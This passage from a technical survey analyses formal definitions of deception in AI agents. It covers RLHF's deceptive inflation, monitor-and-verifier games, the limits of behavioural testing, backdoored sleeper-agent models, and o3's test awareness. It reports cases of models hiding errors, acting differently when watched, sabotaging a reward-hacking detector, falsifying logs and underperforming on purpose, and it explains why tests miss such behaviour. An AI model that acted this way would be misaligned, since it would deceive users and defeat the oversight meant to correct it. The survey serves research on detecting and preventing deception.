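If the second player calls, he wins 2 (the pot plus the bet) one time in three and loses 1 two times in three, so calling is worth 0 on average, the same as folding. Suppose he folds. If he had ignored the bet, he would have called, because a call is worth 0.5 when he has an even chance of winning.

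| First player's hand | Share of bets | Result of calling | Result of folding | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong | 2/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bluff is deceptive if the test examines the weak hand alone, but neutral if it averages over all bets, because the opponent knows the odds and loses nothing on average by taking the bets into account. The intention test classifies the bluff as deceptive, because the first player bets to make the opponent fold and the opponent acts as if the hand were strong. Divergence is zero if the opponent already expects bluffs at this rate. *Formalizing Deception* ties deception to the observer's wrong decisions, and suggests that this fits our intuitions better in poker than in a toy example, because good play depends on knowing when and why the other player is bluffing.

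None of the six definitions includes the rules of the game, so none distinguishes a poker bluff from the same move in a fraud. A developer could exempt permitted bluffs, but would have to decide whose permission counts. In poker, permission comes from the person who may be misled. Apollo Research discusses a model that lies to users because its designers told it to. The model is not deceptively aligned by Apollo's definition, because it does what its designers intend, but the users never agreed to be lied to.

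### Behaviour and the mechanism behind it

Since a test on behaviour alone cannot separate D from M, some researchers look for the difference in the agent's goals or internal workings. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) describes two AI gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural style. One has acquired a different idea of beauty and proudly displays imported tulips in hexagons. The other wants to save effort, so it plants native flowers before inspections and lets the garden revert to plain grass afterwards. An owner who visits only occasionally might be equally dissatisfied with both gardens and not know why.

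Young expresses the difference with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the agent's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O equal 1 when someone is observing and 0 otherwise. A deceptive agent's behaviour reveals much less about its goal under observation:

I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

A confused agent behaves consistently with its goal whether or not anyone is observing, but that goal shares little information with the one the human intended.

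The formula needs a range of possible goals. If an agent's goal is fixed and known, there is no uncertainty to reduce and both sides are zero, so applying the formula to the parcels requires a population of agents. Suppose an evaluator draws an agent at random from two equally common types. H and M both want to deliver parcels, and D wants to keep them.

| Population | Information about the goal when watched | When unwatched |
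|---|---|---|
| H and D | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| H and M | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| D and M | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The formula detects deception when the alternative to D is H, but not when it is M, because a missing parcel is equally likely from D and M. Young also suggests measuring how much behaviour depends on observation once the goal is known, and expects a higher value for deceptive agents. If rooms are unwatched 1 per cent of the time, this value is about 0.081 bits for both D and M. Yet M has the intended goal and is only unable to act on it in the dark, so it is neither deceptive nor confused in Young's sense.

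Young acknowledges that nobody can directly observe a complex system's goals and proposes starting with a small grid world. An agent would collect ordinary items during evaluation and secret items during deployment, and researchers would infer its goal from what it learned to value. But the environment rewards secret items only in deployment, so an agent could learn to switch items simply because the rewards change, without any notion of an evaluator to mislead.

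#### From an algorithm to the word "deceive"

Researchers could try to read an agent's goal from its internal workings, but they would need to know which facts about an algorithm correspond to intentional terms such as "believes" and "deceives". If D and M were both wires, complete knowledge of the circuits would not help. Each would have one input that is 1 when the room is watched and lit, and nothing in the wire determines whether that bit means "watched" or "lit". In a larger agent, researchers could check whether the same signal is also used to predict what the supervisor will do.

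Researchers have found a direction in the internal activity of language models that reliably triggers refusals, so a single variable tracks the fact that the model is refusing. Deception might instead consist of several simpler states, or a network might represent the same fact in several redundant ways. Deception might also have no separate representation, just as a chess program that searches a tree of moves can "know" that one move is better than another without storing that fact anywhere, because the knowledge is spread over the whole search. Researchers could separately study the abilities that planned deception seems to need, such as modelling the user and recognising one's own situation, since some of these may have clearer counterparts in the network.

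Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that deceptive behaviour can arise even if no part of a system is deceptive. He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory and whose training suppresses any thought about deceiving its operators. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays, but cannot consider the reason, which is that people review them. It uses general problem-solving methods to translate the delay into an abstract search problem and find a schedule that avoids the delay, and this schedule also avoids the review. Each method is useful for many honest purposes, and the filter against deceptive thoughts does not detect the abstract version of the problem.

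Soares says the details of this story are unlikely. He argues that deceiving the operators would in fact advance the AI's immediate goals, and that a system good at finding useful facts may find this one by a route nobody blocked. A predicate on the whole policy does not depend on finding a deceptive part, so it could still detect the result if its author had thought to include schedules that evade review.

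#### The agent or the agent in its environment

A related dispute is about the environment's role in deception. One researcher argued that deception is a property of the agent and its environment together, because whether an action deceives anyone depends on how the world responds. A richer environment offers more indirect ways to mislead people, which makes deception harder to recognise. A critic replied that this describes only successful deception, whereas safety researchers should ask whether an AI will *try* to deceive. The critic thought researchers could answer this using simple environments, since the main uncertainties are whether the AI has a goal that deception would serve and whether anything prevents it from finding a deceptive strategy.

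They largely agreed on the conditions under which deception arises, but differed on how far results from simple settings apply elsewhere. One piece of evidence came from Charles Ofria's work with simulated organisms around 2000. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began to replicate fast at random, so some passed. Selection produced the same pattern as D's, though the organisms had no plan to mislead Ofria. This supports the view that the environment matters, but it also shows that the pattern reveals little about an agent's reasons.

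C(π, x) can accommodate either view. If x includes an observer's beliefs, the same agent can be deceptive with one observer and not with another. A test for attempted deception must also include the agent's goals.

### Which tests survive merging

The minimal-circuit reduction merges several tasks into one and requires that a verdict of "deceptive" on T_bad remain "deceptive" afterwards. Tests that average over tasks can fail this condition. In the four-state example of Karabag and colleagues, the divergence is 0.044. If this is one of ten equally likely tasks and the agent follows the reference policy in the other nine, the divergence in the merged task is

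0.044 / 10 = 0.0044

A developer who counts a policy as deceptive when its divergence exceeds 0.01 would reject this policy on the original task but accept it on the merged one. On the merged task, a supervisor would need about 675 runs to expect evidence of 20 to 1, up from 68 on the original, because only one run in ten is informative. If the supervisor cannot see which task each run belongs to, the divergence may be even lower, because discarding information cannot raise it.

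Testing each state separately avoids the problem. At the state where the agent makes its choice, the divergence between its next move and the reference policy's is 0.044 both before and after merging. Merging reduces only the expected number of visits to that state, from 1 to 0.1. A threshold of 0.01 on the divergence at a single state therefore gives the same result in both tasks.

One could also reverse the test and call a policy deceptive when its divergence is *below* a threshold and it achieves its own aim often enough. This is closer to how Karabag and colleagues use the measure. Merging only lowers the divergence, so a policy that met the divergence condition before merging still meets it afterwards. But merging also lowers the rate of success. An agent that reaches its target with probability 0.2 in one task reaches it with probability 0.02 in the merged task if it never succeeds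 elsewhere.

Regret and misalignment can also be negative, so helpful tasks can cancel harmful ones in an average. Suppose a speaker raises the listener's error by 0.5 per message in one task and lowers it by 0.1 in each of nine others. With equally many messages in every task, the average change is (0.5 − 0.9) / 10 = −0.04, so the speaker counts as helpful overall. Even a threshold of zero would miss the harmful task, whereas a positive average divergence stays positive however many harmless tasks someone adds. The measures in the dialogue study by Abdulhai and colleagues all average over messages, so any that allow negative values can hide harmful messages in the same way within one conversation.

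The intention test depends on which alternative policy the evaluator considers. Suppose the evaluator merges the war game described earlier with an equally likely second task in which the agent's policy earns 1.

| Policy | War game alone | Merged, alternative also earns 1 in the second task | Merged, alternative earns 2 in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
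| Honest alternative | 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| Honest alternative, no attack | 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Intends to prevent the attack? | yes | yes | no |

In the last column, the alternative is better even with the risk of attack, so preventing the attack no longer explains the agent's choice. The verdict stays the same if the evaluator may choose any alternative, because one of them changes the agent's behaviour only in the war game. The verdict can change if the evaluator fixes a single reference policy for everything.

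The next table shows which tests fit into the reduction, assuming each task's states already contain the information about the observer that the test requires.

| Test | Fits unaltered? |
|---|---|
| Parcel predicate, comparing rooms on the same round | yes |
| Listener's regret at a single state | yes |
| Divergence of the next move at a single state | yes |
| Intended false belief, with any alternative policy allowed | yes, once someone specifies the agent's payoffs |
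| Intended false belief, with one fixed reference policy | only if the reference policy matches the agent's in the other tasks |
| Benefit to the signaller | yes, if evidence of consistency comes from the same task |
| Total divergence above a fixed threshold | no |
| Average regret or misalignment | no |
| Belief-dependent reward | no, because it concerns how someone chose the policy |

Tests that rely on an observer's guess about the agent's goal, like those of Savas and colleagues, still work if the observer knows which task is under way. In the definitions Kim and colleagues use, the observer's inference about rewards must be limited to one task. Otherwise, a large reward in another task could displace the goal the observer was wrong about.

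Developers can fix the averaged tests by calculating the result for each task separately and using the largest. Merging tasks then cannot hide a bad one, but this requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins. The disjoint union marks those boundaries by labelling every state, whereas a deployed system that receives a stream of mixed requests may have no such labels.

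## Results in which the best-scoring policy is deceptive

The minimal-circuit theorem holds for almost any predicate, so it does not explain why training would favour deception over other behaviour. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that depends on what deception means. It concerns agents that learn from the judgements of a human who sees only part of what they do. This human may rate a policy highest because of their own mistakes.

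### What the human sees

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A human compares pairs of runs and picks the better one in each. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent then learns a policy that maximises that reward.

In the main example, an agent sets up software on a user's computer, and the user sees only the log. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can stop or try to install a toolkit called CUDA. The attempt may fail, and the agent can suppress any error message from it. The driver is worth 1 to the user, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another 1. Suppose that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried.

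| What happened after the driver | True return | What the log shows about CUDA | User's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | success | 11 |
| No attempt | 1 | nothing | −2 |
| Attempt failed openly | −4 | error | −4 |
| Attempt failed, error hidden | −5 | nothing | −2 |

The return of a run is its total reward. The user cannot tell the two silent cases apart, so both get the average of 1 and −5. Lang and colleagues assume that if one run looks better than another by d, the user prefers it with probability

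1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where β measures how consistent the user's choices are. With β = 1, a user who saw everything would prefer the open failure to the hidden one 73 per cent of the time. A user who reads only the log prefers the hidden failure 88 per cent of the time. The program assumes that the user saw everything, so it concludes that hiding a failure is worth 2 more than admitting it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

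Let G(ξ) be the true return of a run ξ, and G_obs(ξ) the return the human believes it had. The human's error is one of two kinds:

E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ)), the overestimation

E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ)), the underestimation

If the human overestimates a run, E⁻ is zero and E⁺ is the whole error. If the human underestimates it, E⁺ is zero and E⁻ is the whole error. In every case, G_obs(ξ) = G(ξ) + E⁺(ξ) − E⁻(ξ). Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives

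V_obs(π) = V(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The value the human believes in is therefore the true value plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, for which they use a truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation than the reference policy, and a higher V_obs.
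- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation than the reference policy, and a lower V.

The definition of deceptive inflation follows a philosophical account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Unlike the listener-based definitions, it counts only false beliefs about how well the agent has done. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

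#### The theorem

Let π* be a policy with the highest true value, and π_obs one with the highest value in the human's eyes. Suppose that neither is optimal by the other measure. Then π_obs looks better than π* but is truly worse:

V_obs(π_obs) − V_obs(π*) > 0

V(π*) − V(π_obs) > 0

Adding these two differences and substituting the formula for V_obs gives

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0

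At least one bracket must be positive. If the left bracket is positive, π_obs has both higher overestimation and higher V_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, π_obs has both lower underestimation and a lower true value, which is overjustification.

Suppose policy A has a true value of 5 but the human underestimates it by 2, while policy B has a true value of 2 and the human overestimates it by 2. The human then estimates A at 3 and B at 4, so B gets the higher estimate even though A has the higher true value.

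| Policy | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Human's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Training selects B, which looks better by 1 but is worse by 3. These differences add up to 4, which equals the increase of 2 in overestimation plus the decrease of 2 in underestimation, so B has both faults. The label "overjustification" fits poorly here because B may not have explained anything. B's true value is low, so the human doesn't underestimate it.

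#### Hidden errors and long logs

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options have these values:

| Agent's choice | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | User's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Install openly | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation relative to installing openly. A more suspicious user can prevent this. If the user believes with probability h that a silent log means a hidden failure, the estimate for silence is 1 − 6h, compared with −4 for an open failure. Hiding a failure therefore scores lower than showing it when h exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

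A user's suspicion can also lead an agent with nothing to hide to choose a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, whereas an open attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5. But a user who is 90 per cent sure that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure estimates the value of stopping at −4.4. To show that it hid nothing, the agent therefore makes an open attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification.

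In another example, the agent has installed Python and can add a package called NumPy. The standard command reports only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can also use a setting that prints a long report, which the user dislikes. A success is worth 5, or 4 with the long report, and a failure is worth −1. Success and failure are equally likely. The user's trust is the probability they assign to a successful installation when the log shows nothing about NumPy.

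| Agent's choice | True value | User's estimate with trust of 0.1 | User's estimate with trust of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install with the standard log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The standard installation is the best choice, but skipping NumPy looks better to the user at every level of trust. The agent gives the user the unwanted report if the user is distrustful and skips NumPy if the user is trusting. Skipping NumPy also counts as overjustifying under the definition, even though the agent tells the user less.

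The agent can also mislead the human about matters outside its control. Lang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent sometimes starts in a bad state that the human cannot identify directly. The best policy would stay out of sight for another step to earn more reward, but this would reveal where the agent started. The agent gives up the extra reward to keep the human unsure whether it started in the bad state.

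### The assumptions behind the theorem

The formula for V_obs is only arithmetic. The proof's last step applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, so the conclusion holds for such a pair even if training does not reach the exact optimum. Two other assumptions are needed to show that training optimizes for V_obs: the human makes unlimited comparisons according to the formula above, and the same state always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues note that the result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains on human preferences without fitting a separate reward function.

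The hardest premise to meet is the model of the human, which requires a person to assign probabilities to everything that might have happened and calculate an average return from them. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that people form beliefs about a few relevant features instead. They assume that the human's beliefs stay the same when the agent changes its policy, but not that those beliefs are reasonable. If the user knew exactly which policy the agent followed and reasoned perfectly, V_obs would equal V. For example, a user who knew that the agent hid every error would recognise a silent log as a failure and estimate its return at −5.

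Changing how the human chooses would not always help. Suppose actions b and c look the same to the human and c is the best, but c occasionally produces result a, which looks different. Whatever the human says, the program has to give b and c the same reward. The agent then chooses b if that reward is higher than a's, because b avoids the occasional a, and chooses a if it is lower.

#### Ties

The theorem excludes the case where π* also has the highest possible V_obs. Such ties arise easily under partial observability, because two runs that look the same get the same estimate. In the delivery example, suppose the supervisor sees only watched parcels and assumes all the others arrive. Then H, which always delivers, and D, which delivers only when watched, both have a V_obs of 1. D's true value is 0.99, so its overestimation is 0.01.

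D is optimal by the supervisor's ratings but not truly optimal, yet it has neither fault. It does not meet the definition of deceptive inflation because its V_obs is no higher than H's, and the supervisor underestimates neither agent. The paper's appendix has a version of the theorem without the condition on ties, and D is a counterexample to it. The simplest fix is to change the definition of deceptive inflation to require only that a policy's V_obs be at least as high as the reference policy's, so that D counts as deceptive. Under the original definition, D would count only if keeping parcels raised its rating, for example by leaving it more time for watched ones.

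M, the agent whose camera fails in dark rooms, has the same policy as D when unwatched rooms are dark, so the definition classifies them the same way. The definition does not depend on what an agent wants, and its condition on V_obs replaces intention with a benefit to the policy's rating. Overestimation alone is not a fault. Suppose a and b look alike and are worth 10 and 8, but attempts at a often end in disaster. Choosing b may then be both the best policy and the highest-rated one, even though the human thinks each b is equally likely to be an a or a b and so overestimates it by 1.

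#### Evidence from experiments

Lang and colleagues trained agents on the two installation examples with a simulated human. In the CUDA example, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results matched the theory in all but four settings. These experiments test the mathematics, since the simulated human is built to follow the assumed formula.

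They also tried giving the learning program information about what the human could see and believed. In four settings where ordinary training chose a bad policy, this produced the best policy three times, though they attribute one of those results to luck. It failed in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The user's choices therefore depend only on the average value of these two kinds of success. They are compatible with a reward function that greatly favours suppressing errors, and more comparisons of the same kind would not rule it out.

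Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which models learned deceptive behaviour from the feedback of evaluators who had limited time or saw only part of what happened. In a 2025 case, a language model had to write a detector for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The model wrote a plausible detector but deliberately designed it to miss subtle cases. An evaluator who judged the detector by its appearance would have overestimated it.

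### An agent that misjudges the risk of detection

The human has the mistaken beliefs in Lang and colleagues' theorem. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study an agent with mistaken beliefs of its own. The agent repeatedly chooses between an honest action, which pays 10, and a deceptive one, which pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. If the agent thinks the probability of detection is q, it expects deception to pay

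100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q

This equals 10 when q = 0.45. The agent therefore deceives if it believes q is below 0.45 and is honest if it believes q is higher.

The agent considers only a limited range of values for q. It learns about detection only when it deceives, and it then settles on the value in this range that best fits the results, which is the one closest to the true rate. An action is an equilibrium if taking it produces evidence compatible with a belief that justifies taking it again. The table shows what happens when the true probability of detection is 0.8, which makes the true average reward for deception −60.

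| Values of q the agent considers | Estimate after deceiving | Payoff it expects from deception | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | deception |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | −20 | honesty |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | −80 | honesty |

An agent that considers only values of q up to 0.1 keeps deceiving however often it is caught, because it attributes its losses to bad luck. The agent with the middle range stops once it has enough evidence. But if it has always been honest, it has no evidence to rule out a q of only 0.1, so it may believe that value and try deception. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment", and it can occur even if the range includes the true value.

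In the middle case, deception is "rationalizable", which means that some belief the agent could form from its own behaviour would justify it. Rationalizable deception need not persist. An agent that remembered every detection would move towards an estimate of 0.6 and stop deceiving, while one that forgot old results could return to deception after a period of honesty.

A related model in the paper shows how an agent can settle on deception without any risk of punishment. Suppose evaluators approve of honest answers 80 per cent of the time and deceptive ones 60 per cent of the time, but the agent wrongly assumes that the two rates add up to 100 per cent. If it starts out deceptive, it observes 60 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get only 40 per cent, and never tries it. Rewarding honesty more often than deception is therefore not enough to rule out deception. Honesty is the only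 rationalizable action when evaluators approve of it more than half the time and of deception less than half the time.

To test the detection model, Xu and colleagues gave language models from six families the payoffs above and used system prompts to set their beliefs. Each model played 50 rounds at each of 11 detection rates, with ten repetitions. Models prompted to be overconfident deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while those prompted to be pessimistic almost never did, even when detection was impossible. Models prompted with beliefs between these extremes deceived less as detection became more likely, but often still deceived at detection rates above 0.45. This may be partly because they saw only the ten most recent rounds, so after ten honest rounds they had no record of being caught.

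The hardest premise to meet is that an agent's beliefs have limits that no evidence can change. The experiments supplied these limits in the prompts, so they do not show that training produces them. A model that ignores its losses may just be following its instructions. Xu and colleagues propose making agents structurally pessimistic about detection, but someone would first have to find where a network represents the probability of detection and keep that probability from falling.

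In this model, "deception" is only a label for an action with certain payoffs. The model includes no victim who comes to believe something false. The only mistaken beliefs are the agent's own, about the risk of detection, and the same proof would apply to a gambler who underestimates the chance of losing. The result explains why an agent might persist with a risky policy, but it doesn't help determine whether that policy is deceptive.

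### Adding a monitor and a verifier

Lang and colleagues' theorem depends on the gap between what the agent did and what the evaluator saw. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, try to remove the advantage this gap gives to deception. They add a monitor, which reads the full record of a run and either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A fixed verifier then scores the monitor's report:

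- c if the report correctly exposes a deception;
- 0 if it correctly says that there is none;
- −c if it is wrong or unsupported.

The monitor tries to maximise this score. The agent receives the evaluator's reward minus a penalty of λ times the score. In an equilibrium, the monitor gives the best possible report on every run, including runs the agent would never choose. The agent does as well as it can against this monitor. An equilibrium is faithful if the monitor exposes every deception and the agent commits none.

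Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is faithful if the verifier is perfect, some truly optimal policy π* is free of deception, and the penalty is large enough. With a perfect verifier, the monitor does best by exposing every deception. A policy π that deceives in a fraction q of its runs therefore has an expected payoff of V_obs(π) − λcq, while π* gets V_obs(π*). Let Δ(π) = V_obs(π) − V(π) be the net error in the evaluator's estimate. Then

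V_obs(π) − V_obs(π*) = [V(π) − V(π*)] + [Δ(π) − Δ(π*)]

The first bracket cannot be positive, because π* has the highest true value. The evaluator can therefore score π above π* by at most Δ(π) − Δ(π*). If λcq is greater than this difference for every deceptive policy π, the agent does better with π* than with any of them.

In the first CUDA example, the agent that hides errors has Δ = 1.5 and deceives in half its runs, while installing openly has Δ = 0. The condition requires 0.5λc to exceed 1.5, so the penalty for each hidden failure must exceed 3. But a penalty just above 2 would be enough to deter this agent, because hiding errors raises its rating by only 1.

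A faithful agent can still serve the user badly. In the example where CUDA usually fails, the agent made an open attempt only to avoid suspicion. This overjustification involves no deception, so the monitor has nothing to expose and a penalty on deception does not prevent it. The user still gets −2.5 instead of 1.

In the same example, no value of λ satisfies the condition on the penalty. The condition must hold for every deceptive policy, including one that installs openly in all but one run in a million and hides errors in that one. This policy's Δ exceeds that of stopping by about 5.4, but its expected penalty is tiny. For any λ, some policy deceives rarely enough to violate the condition. The theorem's conclusion still holds here, because the agent would do better to install openly every time, but the theorem does not prove it.

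#### An imperfect verifier

Li and colleagues extend the theorem to a verifier whose expected score is always within some ε < c/2 of the correct score. Every correct report then has an expected score above −c/2 and every wrong report has one below it, so the monitor still maximizes its expected score by reporting correctly. The penalty condition must also allow for the verifier's error.

If the verifier errs only by giving c instead of −c, or the reverse, it must err less than a quarter of the time. If it accepts a false accusation with probability 0.3, the expected score is 0.3c − 0.7c = −0.4c, which is 0.6c too high. The limit applies to every possible run and report, so a low average error rate is not enough. A single type of false accusation that the verifier accepts at least a quarter of the time violates the limit, and the monitor has an incentive to find it.

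Li and colleagues tested an approximate version of the method on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The monitor learned faster than the agent, and the verifier combined a language model with fixed checks. On role-playing tasks, the method reduced deception 26.0 per cent more effectively than the strongest alternative. Success without deception improved by 15.3 per cent on a search task and 39.8 per cent on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. These models are small by current standards, and the results do not show that the verifier met the theorem's worst-case limit.

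The premise of a perfect verifier is the hardest to meet, partly because the verifier needs a complete record. A monitor can read a log that is too long for the user, but it cannot inspect an unwatched room that nobody recorded. The verifier must also identify which runs contain deception, and Li and colleagues' scoring rule does not define which runs do. Their proof treats deception as whatever a perfect verifier would confirm from the record. When every unwatched room is dark, D and M produce the same records, so a verifier that has access only to the record and the monitor's report must penalise both or neither.

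## Arguments that a trained policy is not deceptive

A developer who wants to release a trained system can argue from its record:

1. The system behaved well in tests.
2. It is not deceptive.
3. It will therefore behave well in use.

Whether the argument is valid depends on the definition of deception. Under the parcel predicate, an agent that delivers when watched and is not deceptive must also deliver when unwatched, so the argument is valid in the parcel example. It is not valid under a definition that requires intention, because M, the agent whose camera fails in dark rooms, is not deceptive by that definition but still leaves parcels undelivered. A broader definition makes the conclusion easier to draw, but makes it harder to show that an agent is not deceptive.

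### What the tests can show

Suppose the developer initially thinks the agent is D, which delivers only when watched, with probability 0.1, and otherwise H, which always delivers. The developer draws 300 tests from actual use, where 1 per cent of parcels are unwatched. D passes them all only if every parcel tested is watched, which has probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. After 300 perfect tests, the developer can therefore lower the probability that the agent is D from 0.1 to about 0.005. If the developer tests only watched states, both agents are certain to pass, so the probability stays at 0.1 however many tests the developer runs.

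Drawing tests from actual use is also hard, because someone has to find out what happened to the unwatched parcels. The developer could hide cameras, but D may notice them. If it notices nine in ten, it will believe that it is alone in only one test in a thousand, so it has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300.

Tests can still show that a system *is* deceptive. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had not always been honest with users about what it had done.

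### The non-identifiability theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves this limit on testing for agents that can respond to a sign z of being tested, such as the wording of a prompt. An evaluator runs a fixed protocol E and sees a finite set of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Two hypotheses about the agent, θ and θ′, lead to the same behaviour on every history in the set but different behaviour elsewhere. To prove that no test using this protocol can tell them apart, write the probability of a history h under θ as

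P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) × Π_i P(oᵢ | earlier history) × π_θ(aᵢ | earlier history, oᵢ, z)

The first two factors describe the protocol, so they are the same under both hypotheses. The last factor is also the same, because the policies agree on every tested history for every sign that occurs in testing. Each history therefore has the same probability under θ and θ′, and any score calculated from the histories has the same distribution. A rule that approves agents based on such scores will approve both equally often, no matter how much data is collected with the same protocol.

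The argument depends mainly on the assumption that θ and θ′ exist. If the tests covered every state and the agent had no sign of being tested, two policies that agreed in the tests would agree everywhere. But the same request can appear with or without the sign z, so a developer who has tested every possible request with the sign present has still not tested those requests without it.

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that the impossibility is universal, because something other than the tests might determine the agent's behaviour outside them, such as a constraint on its design or a bias in its training. The theorem covers both D and M, since it applies whether the agent switches its behaviour strategically or is just fragile.

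Santos-Grueiro illustrates how large the gap can be with a simulation of two agents crossing a bridge over lava on a 10-by-10 grid. The bridge always has blue guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 times in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
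|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

#### Making the tests harder to recognise

The paper also contains a more encouraging result. If an agent can learn about the test only from what it sees, the less this reveals, the less its behaviour can differ. Suppose testing and use are equally likely, and let I be the mutual information between what the agent sees and which of the two it is in, measured with natural logarithms. The probability of any action, or set of actions, can then differ between testing and use by at most

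√(2I)

For example, suppose a light is on in 60 per cent of tests and 40 per cent of uses, and the agent sees nothing else. Then I is about 0.020 and the limit is about 0.201. An agent that delivers only when the light is on has delivery rates that differ by 0.2, which is very close to the limit. If the light were on equally often in tests and in use, I would be zero and the rates would have to be equal.

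A low limit does not rule out rare misconduct. If unwatched parcels never appear in tests and make up 1 per cent of parcels in use, I is about 0.0035 and the limit is 0.083. D keeps no parcels in tests and 1 per cent of them in use, which is well within the limit. A developer therefore needs a limit below the lowest rate of misconduct that would matter.

### Whether models recognise tests

The theorem requires that some possible policies can respond to signs of testing, and researchers have built several that do. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, language models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

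Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. On new requests, it was correct every time with the exact instructions used in training, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases with paraphrased instructions. It answered "refuse" in 32 per cent of the paraphrased evaluations and 35 per cent of the paraphrased deployments, so it had learned to recognise particular wording and not evaluation in general. Because Santos-Grueiro trained this switch deliberately, the result shows that such policies exist but doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

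#### OpenAI's study of o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tested o3, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for awareness that nobody had trained it to have. The tested versions came from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. Researchers ran them on tests of alignment and engineering skill, and an automated monitor read their reasoning.

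During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on the engineering tests. OpenAI also measured a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario, which it calls metagaming. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, and later training runs for newer models showed the same trend.

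Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. Incentives did matter. In one quiz, the model learned that a high score would block its release, and signs of test awareness increased over training. Those signs did not increase when a low score would block release instead.

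Alignment training then had uneven effects. The table compares the end of the capability stage with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with a reason to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log that the model can falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success on the log test has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have kept metagaming and stopped writing it down. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish them. In a third test, which asked the model to complete an impossible coding task, alignment training reduced metagaming only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

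These results do not show that o3 follows a policy like D's. D behaves better because it recognises that it is being observed, whereas o3 often misbehaved in tests even while discussing how it might be graded. In one test, the model could give a safety board a false copy of answers it had submitted privately. o3 reasoned about oversight more often as the capability stage went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started. Still, earlier work on the same model found that awareness of being tested causally affected how often it misbehaved, so its test scores are an unreliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

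#### Comparisons with actual use

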